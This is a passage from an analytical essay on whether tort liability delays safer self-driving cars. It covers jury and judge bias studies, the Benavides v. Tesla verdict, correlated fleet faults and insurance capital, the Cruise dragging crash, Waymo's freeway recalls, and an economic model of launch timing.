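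Makers also receive some credit through the price of their machines. If human drivers had to pay for all the harm they caused, driving would cost them $1,000 million in this example. Under strict liability, the machine's price would include only $100 million for harm. The $900 million difference equals the value of the harm that switching prevents, so the maker would need no further credit. If the government also paid the maker $900 million, that would count the prevented deaths twice and make the machine appear $1,800 million cheaper than driving.

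Drivers bear much less than the full cost. If their charged share is 33 per cent, they bear $330 million, and the machine is still $230 million cheaper under strict liability. If it is 8 per cent, which leaves out their own injuries, they bear $80 million, and the machine is $20 million more expensive. The missing credit is therefore the same money as the harm that drivers don't pay for, so premises 1 and 3 describe one problem, and correcting both separately would overcorrect it.

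Buyers may give makers less credit than the drivers' share would justify. Marchant and Lindor note that consumers tend to undervalue products that reduce future risks. Insurers have better information, and Abbott expects them to charge less for self-driving cars and perhaps more for human drivers.

The law could also close the gap by making human drivers pay more in damages. Abbott proposes that once machines are safer and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a machine would have done. Drivers would then owe damages for many crashes that count as blameless today. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) describes a similar approach, which would allow machines once they were marginally safer than people and hold both to the same standard. It warns that the consequences could be dramatic. But a higher standard would do little about drivers who can't pay unless states also required them to carry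 more insurance. Governments could instead reward the benefit directly, and Abbott suggests grants, tax breaks or credits for people who buy self-driving cars.

### One person's death and another's rescue

A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients must still compensate one he carelessly injures. Many legal philosophers explain this through corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs someone must repair the harm to that particular victim, so what the surgeon did for other patients is irrelevant. In *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, Coleman replies to Porat that tort law has its own idea of how duties and damages fit together, and that Porat's examples present no problem once one understands that idea.

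Porat recognises the difficulty when the person who benefits is not the person who suffers. Suppose a driver speeding a wounded passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian, and the speeding adds 500 of risk for pedestrians but removes 400 for the passenger. With the offset, the pedestrian would receive only one-fifth of the usual damages because the passenger had a better chance of survival. Porat suggests, as a compromise, allowing the offset only when both risks fall on the same person, as they do for the doctor's patient. Before treatment, that patient would prefer a rule that gives the doctor no reason to practise defensive medicine.

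Self-driving cars fall between these two examples. A pedestrian killed by one gains nothing from the lives it saved, but these cars may have made that pedestrian much safer before the crash, as Waymo's lower rate of pedestrian injuries suggests. People whose own risk has fallen might accept lower damages if it meant the cars were released sooner.

That argument fails for anyone the machines put in more danger. Abbott imagines cars that are better than people at avoiding collisions in general but worse at avoiding white cars, and would apply the same rule as long as total collisions fell. The occupants of white cars would then face more danger so that others could be safer, and would also receive less compensation if courts reduced their damages to reflect the others' gains. A fairer credit would need separate figures for groups such as cyclists, children and wheelchair users, and the smaller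 the group, the longer it would take to collect enough data.

### Proving the benefit

Huber doubted that a company could speak honestly for the people its products protect. Gillette and Krier reply that claiming a benefit is different from giving reliable evidence of it, and that defendants have a strong incentive to find such evidence. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers support their reply. Waymo chose its own methods, but an injured person's experts could challenge those methods at trial. In one of Abbott's examples, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, and would lose the protection of the negligence standard if the injured person showed that the real figure was one per 50 million.

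Evidence that a product is safer than the alternatives helps its maker only if the court admits it. Makers of all-terrain vehicles have tried to show juries that their products are safer than snowmobiles or motorcycles. According to Marchant and Lindor, courts have generally excluded such comparisons as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial, and in 1995 Wisconsin's highest court overturned a verdict for Honda because the jury had heard one. The comparison should be more relevant for a self-driving car, because it replaces a human driver on the same trip, whereas few people buy an all-terrain vehicle in place of a snowmobile.

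Courts have allowed makers to use such figures after the injured person presented statistics about the product's dangers, including to argue against punitive damages. In an Alaska case, the injured side won but appealed because the jury had heard the comparison. Marchant and Lindor infer that the injured side thought the comparison had substantially reduced its award.

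## How juries and courts treat machine error

A defendant may have to pay more for the same injury when a machine causes it than when a person does. A jury could blame a machine for a mistake it would forgive in a person, or award more money because the defendant is a manufacturer. Either tendency would increase the share of the machine's harm that its maker pays for. If the maker had to pay more than the full cost of the harm its machines caused, premise 2 would hold in its strongest form.

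### Verdicts against drivers and manufacturers

Smith compared American verdicts from 2006 to 2015 in a Westlaw database. In cases over road deaths, defendants won 38 per cent of negligence verdicts and 64 per cent of product liability verdicts. When they lost, the median award was $2 million for negligence and $5 million for product liability. The last column of the table gives a rough value for each tried case, calculated as the plaintiff's chance of winning times the median award.

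| Type of case | Cases | Defendant won | Median award if plaintiff won | Rough value per tried case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road death, negligence | 2,670 | 38% | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Road death, product liability | 230 | 64% | $5 million | $1.8 million |
| Paraplegia, road negligence | 123 | 30% | $9 million | $6.3 million |
| Paraplegia, product liability (all products) | 63 | 72% | $10 million | $2.8 million |
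| Quadriplegia, road negligence | 102 | 26% | $15 million | $11.1 million |
| Quadriplegia, product liability (all products) | 91 | 51% | $14 million | $6.9 million |
| Any road injury, negligence | 81,842 | 35% | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Any road injury, product liability | 4,706 | 53% | $2 million | $940,000 |

By this measure, a death case is worth about 45 per cent more under product liability than under negligence. A paralysis case is worth less under product liability, because juries award similar sums but manufacturers win far more often than negligence defendants. Across all road injuries, a product case is worth nearly 50 times as much as a negligence case, but the gap is probably due mostly to which cases lawyers accept. Proving a defect requires expensive expert witnesses, so few lawyers would bring a product claim over a sprained neck.

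Waymo would pay more per mile than human drivers only if its claims cost thirteen times as much each. In the figures for deaths and paralysis, which compare injuries of similar severity, the difference is far smaller.

Smith used medians rather than averages because a few enormous awards would distort an average. But medians ignore the size of the largest awards, which a manufacturer still has to pay, so the table may understate its total costs. On the other hand, many awards shrink after the trial. Smith cites a 1989 federal study of five states in which appeals and later settlements reduced the total by 43 per cent.

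Some of the largest awards consist mostly of punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. They accompany about 1 per cent of awards for negligent driving. Westlaw's parent company found them in 4 to 27 per cent of the product liability cases it examined from 2008 to 2014, but a study of state courts found them in only 1 per cent of the product cases that plaintiffs won in 2005.

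Very few claims reach a verdict. Of roughly 4,000 motor injury cases that ended in federal trial courts in 2015, only 3 per cent went to trial. Most settlements are private. In public settlements over road deaths, the median was $400,000 for negligence and $700,000 for product liability, both less than a tenth of the $9 million at which the government then valued a death. The negligence median may be lower partly because drivers have small insurance policies.

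The cars in these product cases also had human drivers. The claims were typically about a fuel tank that caught fire or a roof that collapsed, so the verdicts are evidence of how juries treat manufacturers, but not of how they would treat a machine that drove badly.

### Judges and a self-driving taxi

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American, to read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because of glare from a mirrored building. In half of the copies a person was driving, and in the other half the taxi drove itself. The injury and the defendant, a taxi company, were the same in both versions, so hostility to companies cannot explain the results. The judges who read about the self-driving taxi also learned that such cars had about as many accidents as cars with drivers.

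In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 per cent of the fault when it was self-driving and 43 per cent when a human was driving. In those states, a victim who is mostly to blame receives nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered something from 67 per cent of the judges in the self-driving version and 51 per cent in the human-driven version.

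The human driver had a name in some copies. Judges assigned 39 per cent of the fault to Brad, 43 per cent to DeShawn and 47 per cent to Bonnie. They assigned significantly more fault to the self-driving taxi than to Brad or DeShawn, but not significantly more than to Bonnie.

In the second study, the company had accepted full liability, and 436 other judges had to set damages for the pedestrian's pain and suffering after a severe concussion. About a fifth gave no figure. The rest awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical judge showed no bias. Part of the difference in averages arose because fewer judges awarded nothing in the self-driving version (6 per cent) than in the human-driven one (13 per cent).

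Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars, but accept that the result on fault could be reasonable. A driver can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, while a software failure may mean that a team of engineers did too little testing. The result on damages is harder to defend, because the injury was the same in both cases.

The judges assigned the self-driving taxi 1.21 times as much of the fault and awarded 1.29 times as much in damages. Multiplied together, these effects mean that the same injury would cost the taxi's operator roughly 56 per cent more than if a human had been driving. This assumes that both effects would appear in a single case. The judges were also answering a short questionnaire, without lawyers to argue either side or witnesses to explain how the car worked.

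### When people blame the human more

When nobody is driving, ordinary people react much as the judges did. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, Pollanen and colleagues (2020) asked 396 participants about crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, participants put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. In a driving simulator experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people using an automated driving feature blamed it for a crash that another car had clearly caused.

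*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* offers an explanation for such reactions. After a crash that was not the self-driving car's fault, people notice that its occupant was not in control and imagine what would have happened if the occupant had been driving. This supports Smith's concern that a manufacturer could have to pay when another driver runs a stop sign and hits one of its cars.

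The findings are less consistent when a person and a machine share the driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich review one experiment in which people blamed the machine less than the human when both made errors, and another in which they blamed the human more for a fatal crash. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes an online study in which participants put most of the blame on drivers of partly automated cars, even though the researchers argued that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided the crash. However, a study in the journal *Risk Analysis* found the reverse, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*.

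Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable* found that participants from China and South Korea held even the occupants of fully driverless cars responsible. The participants did not think the occupants had more control over the driving, but expected them to foresee what might happen if they used such a car.

Blaming a machine is also different from making its maker pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to blame that people direct at software. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a data loss or a dangerous weight-loss plan. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and were asked to divide the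 fault again.

In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors blamed the AI. In the second, jurors shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. Suppose a juror gives the AI 30 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss. If that share moves to the company, the company owes $30,000 more. If it moves to the victim, the victim's compensation falls by $30,000 and the company owes nothing extra. Jurors' hostility towards a machine can therefore leave its maker paying for less than its share of the harm.

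Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies that deploy AI without reasonable care "jointly and severally" liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from the company even if the user was also at fault. None of their cases involved cars, and people are less likely to blame a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi than someone who followed a chatbot's diet. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho, 2026), an experiment registered in March, should provide more evidence on cars. It assigns 4,200 people to judge a driverless-car case in a legal setting and tests whether explaining that tort law is meant to prevent accidents reduces bias.

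### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

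McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the name Autopilot misled drivers. Tesla blamed McGee. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

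Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes how a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent in August 2025. CBT News puts the total damages at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages against Tesla and the remaining $129 million was compensation for the victims. Tesla owes the punitive damages plus 33 per cent of the compensation, or about $43 million, for a total of about $243 million.

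Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages assessed against Tesla, according to Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

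| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla pays | As a share of the $129 million in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $243 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages reduced to three times compensatory | $170 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages removed | $43 million | 33% |
| Judgment reversed | $0 | 0% |

The jury found Tesla responsible for a third of the victims' losses, but if the judgment stands, Tesla will pay almost twice what the jury valued all the losses at. The excess comes entirely from the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them.

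*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out some safety technologies because it had included another, and that companies would therefore be safer from lawsuits if they offered none. It says that McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also says that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind.

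The verdict is weaker evidence of bias against machines than its size suggests. The jurors assigned twice as much fault to the human as to the manufacturer, much like participants in some shared-control experiments. The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, and a company that described its system accurately would not face that complaint.

Other juries have sided with Tesla. In 2023, it won the first American trial over a claim that Autopilot had led to a death, its second jury victory that year (Carrier Management, 2023). A Model 3 had left a highway near Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour and hit a palm tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that two injured passengers asked for $400 million plus punitive damages and received nothing. Tesla's two wins and one very expensive loss fit the pattern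 in Smith's table, where manufacturers usually win but pay heavily when they lose.

Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In 2026 it settled with the family of Johna Story, a pedestrian killed in Arizona by a Model Y running the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. In September it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributes that settlement to a ruling that let the plaintiffs pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Tesla did not disclose the terms of either settlement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it paid more than a careless driver's insurer would have.

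All these cars had a person in the driver's seat who was supposed to supervise. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 also had one. Uber soon settled with her family, and early reports did not give the amount (Hawkins, *Uber settles with victim's family after fatal self-driving car crash*). No jury appears to have reached a verdict over a crash caused by a car with nobody at the wheel.

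### Whether courts are too hard on new risks

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk and liability, argues that courts are biased against novel risks. The dangers of a new product are known less precisely than those of an old one, and people tend to treat an uncertain risk as worse than a familiar risk of the same average size. If jurors do this, a new product will attract more liability than an older one that does as much harm.

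Research on risk perception partly supports this argument. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that people worry most about hazards that are vivid, unusual, unfamiliar or imposed on them. Self-driving cars are all of these to pedestrians, at least in a city that has only just allowed them. Gillette and Krier describe similar attitudes, such as fear of nuclear power stations among people who accept conventional ones. They add that courts had already relaxed some rules for public risks, including those on what victims must prove about the cause of their injuries.

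Gillette and Krier reply that critics focus too much on what happens in court and pay too little attention to the many victims of widespread harm who never sue. Someone who develops cancer twenty years after a chemical leak may not know about the leak, may be unable to prove it caused the disease, or may have a claim too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. A company can therefore pay for much less harm than it causes, even if juries favour the few victims who sue.

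Suppose a chemical injures 1,000 people and each loses $100,000, for a total of $100 million. Only 100 of them sue, and 50 win. If hostile juries award twice the actual loss, the company pays $10 million, or 10 per cent of the harm. Awards would have to be twenty times the loss for the company to pay for all of it. In this case, smaller awards would widen the gap between what the company pays and the harm it caused.

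Gillette and Krier argue that critics who want judges to defer to expert agencies have not shown that the agencies would strike this balance better than courts do. They don't claim that courts get it right.

Their defence of courts is much weaker for car crashes. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi knows immediately that they are injured and which company's car hit them. The company can also afford to pay, unlike many drivers. The main remaining obstacle is the cost of proving a design defect, which may discourage claims over minor injuries unless the company settles them. Because fewer claims go unfiled, any bias among jurors is more likely to make the company pay more in total than the harm its cars cause.

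On balance, the evidence suggests that machine error costs more than human error in serious crashes, but not many times more. Smith's figures for deaths suggest a surcharge of about 45 per cent, and the judges' answers suggest about 56 per cent, although the paralysis cases point the other way. If the charged shares were otherwise equal, a surcharge of 50 per cent would outweigh the safety advantage of any machine less than a third safer than human drivers. Punitive damages in a single case could produce the 5.6-fold ratio needed to outweigh an 82 per cent safety advantage, but a maker would have to lose such cases regularly to raise its average cost that much.

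## Errors repeated across a whole fleet

The comparisons so far have used average costs. But a maker also has to survive its worst years, which can be far worse than anything a motor insurer faces. A correlated failure, in which many copies of a system make the same error for the same reason, costs more to insure than separate errors that do equal harm.

### Equal harm, unequal premiums

Suppose each of a million drivers has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100,000 injury, independently of the others. On average they cause 10,000 injuries a year, or $1 billion of harm. The number of injuries varies little from year to year. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. There will be more than 10,300 injuries in only about one year in 700, so an insurer that collects $1,000 from each driver and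 holds another $30 million can almost always pay.

Now suppose a million self-driving cars run the same software, which has a 10 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault. In a year with the fault, the cars cause 100,000 injuries, or $10 billion of harm, and in other years they injure nobody. The harm again averages $1 billion a year, but it is concentrated in about one year in ten.

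If the insurer charges $1,000 per car, it needs ten years of premiums to pay for one bad year. The chance that the first nine years pass without the fault is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. To cover a bad year from the start, the insurer needs $9 billion from investors, who will want a return for the risk. The table is based on an assumed return of 8 per cent a year.

| | A million drivers | A million cars with one possible fault |
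|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm in most years | $970 million to $1.03 billion | $0 |
| Harm in a bad year | Slightly more | $10 billion |
| Capital needed on top of premiums | $30 million | $9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per car | $2.40 | $720 |
| Premium per car | About $1,002 | About $1,720 |

The fleet's insurance costs about 70 per cent more, although the average harm is the same.

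Even a small correlation between cars' errors can make the total number of injuries much harder to predict. If n cars each have a chance p of causing an injury, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the total is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For a million cars, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury, a correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 100 injuries to about 3,150, or from 1 per cent of the average to 31 per cent. An insurer can make independent risks more predictable by covering more drivers, but it can't spread a shared risk by covering more copies of the same car.

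The insurer can pass some of that risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. If a reinsurer covers ten such fleets with unrelated software, the standard deviation of its losses is about 95 per cent of its average loss, compared with 300 per cent for one fleet. Covering several fleets reduces this variation less if the ten makers buy their maps or sensors from the same supplier.

The insurer can also cap what it pays. With a cap of $2 billion, the maker must pay the other $8 billion itself. If it has no other money, it is judgment-proof for that amount, and the policy covers only 20 per cent of the average harm. Concentrated losses can therefore lead a financially weak company to pay too little, while a financially strong one pays extra for capital.

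For a company that insures itself fully, the extra cost can cancel most of a large safety advantage. If a machine were 82 per cent safer than people, but all the harm it caused came from rare shared faults and its maker had to compensate everyone, its users would pay about $31 instead of $18 for every $100 of harm that human drivers cause. That is close to the $33 that drivers bear on the earlier estimate. Real fleets should pay less, because many of their crashes are unrelated. A parent company as large as Alphabet can also cover a bad year from its own profits, which a start-up can't do.

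### Exclusions and dedicated policies

Some insurers began to exclude AI from their ordinary policies in 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applied to almost any use of AI, for policies such as those that protect company directors from lawsuits.

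In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla introduced an insurance policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools cause losses by performing worse than expected.

Chatbots are harder to insure than robotaxis. Thousands of businesses may build on the same model, so one fault could produce claims under thousands of policies at once. Insurers also have few past chatbot losses to base premiums on, while for robotaxis they have years of mileage and claims.

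### How one crash stopped Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the light when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles an hour, stopped for a moment, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath it.

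Cruise (2024) later released an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the collision software relied on, and the software wrongly registered a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it kept going.

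Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but an attentive one would have noticed the impact and stayed put. Dragging her was therefore the machine's error, and other Cruise cars could have repeated it.

Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 driving systems to install one software update, and cut 24 per cent of its staff.

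The department considered the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials, but nobody at Cruise brought it up in these meetings. In most of them, employees played a video and waited for questions, although a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it.

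The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". In a report that Cruise filed with a state regulator in January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. It had not interviewed the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

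Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million (Mathews, 2024, *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*), a small sum compared with the other consequences.

| Consequence | Size | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8–12 million | Liability |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 | Cruise's false report |
| Suspension in California | All driverless service in the state | Regulation, prompted by the crash and by Cruise's silence about the dragging |
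| National pause and recall | 950 driving systems | The shared fault, a federal investigation and lost public trust |
| Budget cut in the six months after the crash | $1 billion a year | GM's decision |

In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding its robotaxi business and concentrate on cars for private owners, citing the time and money needed to expand the service. *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) reports that GM also cited growing competition. Cruise had lost $9.2 billion before tax between GM's purchase of it in 2016 and the spring of 2024, about a thousand times the settlement.

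Liability was not trivial for a fleet of Cruise's size, though it did not close the company. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, so the settlement came to roughly $2 a mile. Smith estimated liability of 17 cents a mile for machines no safer than people. Cruise would have had to drive between 47 and 71 million miles without another payout to bring its average down to that level.

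The suspension probably did more damage, and Cruise might have avoided it by telling officials about the dragging immediately, though a recall would still have been necessary. Whether GM would have kept funding Cruise is less clear. The robotaxi business was already losing large sums, but the competitors GM complained about also had an easier time while Cruise's cars were off the road.

### Waymo's freeway ban

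A shared fault can stop a service even when nobody is hurt. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. On 11 November, after further incidents, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. One car had also tried to get past police holding back traffic.

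When California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, the Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

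Two federal recalls followed, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was issued because the cars entered closed freeway lanes, and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. At the end of November, one of the faults still had no fix. California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

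Waymo told Fortune that no collisions or injuries had resulted. If so, there was no injured person to claim damages, and the pressure on the company came from regulators and its own caution. If such pressure stopped the whole fleet for a week, Waymo would lose about $10 million in fares, as much as Cruise's settlement, assuming $20 for each of its more than half a million weekly rides. California's order was narrower, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets.

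If a hundred human drivers enter closed freeway lanes, the police may fine them, but everyone else can still use the freeway. Treating a fleet differently makes sense because any of its cars may repeat one car's mistake. But if the machines are safer than people on freeways as well as in cities, banning the fleet from freeways also puts some passengers in more danger by sending them back to human drivers.

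### Why concentration may improve deterrence

Concentrating liability can put the cost of an error on the party best able to prevent it. Suppose one kind of mistake at junctions causes 1,000 injuries a year among a million drivers, and the harm totals $100 million, or $100 per driver. A course that cured the habit would cost $150, so it would not be worth taking, even for a driver who had to pay for all the harm they caused.

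If a million cars make the same mistake, their maker can fix them all with one software change. If the change costs $50 million, it pays for itself in six months under strict liability. The maker also has engineers who can find the cause of the mistake, which no individual driver could do for the rest of the fleet.

One correction to shared software reaches every machine that runs it. A driver who injures a cyclist may be more careful afterwards, but a million other drivers cannot learn from that crash. After one of its cars dragged someone, Cruise wrote a single update to keep all its cars from doing so in the same way again.

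Stopping a faulty fleet quickly greatly reduces the harm. In the earlier example, the fault causes 100,000 injuries in a bad year, or about 1,900 a week at a steady rate. If the maker notices the fault and stops the cars after two weeks, there are about 3,800 injuries, costing $385 million instead of $10 billion. The average cost falls from $1 billion a year to less than $40 million, and the insurer needs far less capital. Fear of liability gives the maker a reason to watch for such faults, and an insurer that could lose billions has a reason to inspect the software before covering it.

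A quick response can't help if something like a bad update or a hack causes a fault in every car at once. A correction can also reach the whole fleet and fail to solve the problem. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes months after the June recall. Regulators could still demand another fix from one company, which they could never do with a million drivers.

Electronic records can make errors easier to prove, too. In the San Francisco crash, the Nissan's driver left the scene, while the robotaxi kept a 45-second video from nine cameras and enough data for engineers to time events to hundredths of a second. An injured person with access to such records doesn't have to rely on witnesses. But the company holds the records, and Cruise's first two federal crash reports left out the dragging, so courts and regulators need the power to obtain the original data.

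Some lawyers fear that one fault could produce enough lawsuits to ruin an industry. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers this unlikely, at least for large developers. Crash injuries usually appear immediately, unlike the diseases that asbestos caused, so a developer can count them and estimate what it owes. Lawyers once predicted a similar number of claims over nanotechnology, but those claims were never filed.

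Johnson also expects courts to resist combining crash claims into class actions, in which one case decides many people's claims. Crashes differ in weather, road, injuries and what the victim was doing. Judges can more easily group separate lawsuits for the stages before trial, but Johnson notes that grouped lawsuits often end in settlements that suit the defendant.

This argument is strongest for a fleet whose crashes have different causes. If the same software fault injured 5,000 people, their claims would share a central question, and evidence that proved the fault in one trial would help in the others. The company could owe damages to all of them even without a class action. At $100,000 each, the total would be $500 million, which a large developer could pay but a small one might not be able to.

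## Whether liability delays safer products

Liability delays a safer machine only if the company that expects to pay for accidents launches later, sells fewer machines or gives up. Premise 4 is that companies do this. Economists have tested this with models of the launch decision and with data on manufacturers' research, medical implants and small aircraft.

### A model of the launch decision

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a company with no competitors that could develop a self-driving car. The company decides how much to spend on safety research, when to launch the car and what to charge for it. Most of the model's figures come from the US car market.

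The company starts with no relevant knowledge. Research adds to its stock of knowledge, S, which shrinks by 7 per cent a year unless the company keeps spending. Each of its cars has 0.12 / (0.05 + S) accidents a year, so the cars become safer as S grows. A conventional car has 0.074 accidents a year, and the average accident causes $39,200 of damage.

Buyers choose between this car and a conventional one, which costs $34,800. Some value being driven more than others do. Buyers also consider the accident costs they expect to bear, which are only part of the damage. In the model, the buyer of a conventional car bears about $22,000 of the $39,200, or 56 per cent, well above the rough estimate of 33 per cent for American drivers.

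The law makes the company pay a fixed share of the damage its cars cause, however careful it was. Buyers bear part of the rest. The company launches as soon as its keenest customer would pay enough to cover the cost of making the car plus the expected damages. That customer gains about $1,000 a year from being driven, and giving up a conventional car saves another $1,630 a year in accident costs. The launch therefore comes when

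accidents per car per year = $2,630 / cost per accident to the company and the buyer together.

The table works out this condition, and the model's condition for the long run, at three levels of liability.

| Company's share of the damage | Cost per accident to company and buyer | Accidents per 100 cars a year at launch | Accidents per 100 cars a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22,000 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
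| 29% | $29,200 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| 100% | $39,200 | 6.7, if it got that far | The company never develops the car |

With no liability, the company launches a car that has about 60 per cent more accidents than a conventional one, because a few buyers like being driven enough to accept the danger. Liability makes the company wait until the car is safer. Liability also improves safety in the long run, but only slightly, because buyers already pay more for a car that is less likely to cost them money.

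The drawback is that liability reduces spending on safety research in the early years. This research saves the company damages on every car it sells, so liability is a strong reason to invest once it sells many cars. Before the launch it sells none, and liability mainly reduces its expected profit. For the first eight years, the company builds up knowledge fastest with no liability, and a company with a 29 per cent share of the liability needs 20 years to get ahead. At that share, it launches after 7.3 years, when a company with much less liability would already be selling cars that have fewer accidents than conventional ones.

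The company never starts developing the car if liability is above 29 per cent. This is the model's strongest support for premise 4, but Dawid and Muehlheusser chose a research cost that would produce a cut-off. The company would develop the car at any level of liability if research were cheap enough, and wouldn't develop it even with no liability if research were expensive enough. The 29 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much liability a real carmaker could bear.

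A simpler model, in which buyers choose between two finished cars, would miss the risk that the company stops developing the self-driving car. At a 29 per cent share, accidents involving the mature self-driving car cost the company and buyer about $960 a year, compared with $1,630 for the buyer of a conventional car. Judged by these amounts alone, liability doesn't put the self-driving car at a disadvantage. The company is still on the verge of abandoning it, because it must pay for years of research before it has a car that good to sell. Friedman and Talley (2019), whose work Dawid and Muehlheusser discuss, also model traffic with both kinds of car. They compare how well different negligence rules control accidents, but their model leaves out investment and so can't show a delay.

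### A fixed standard of safety

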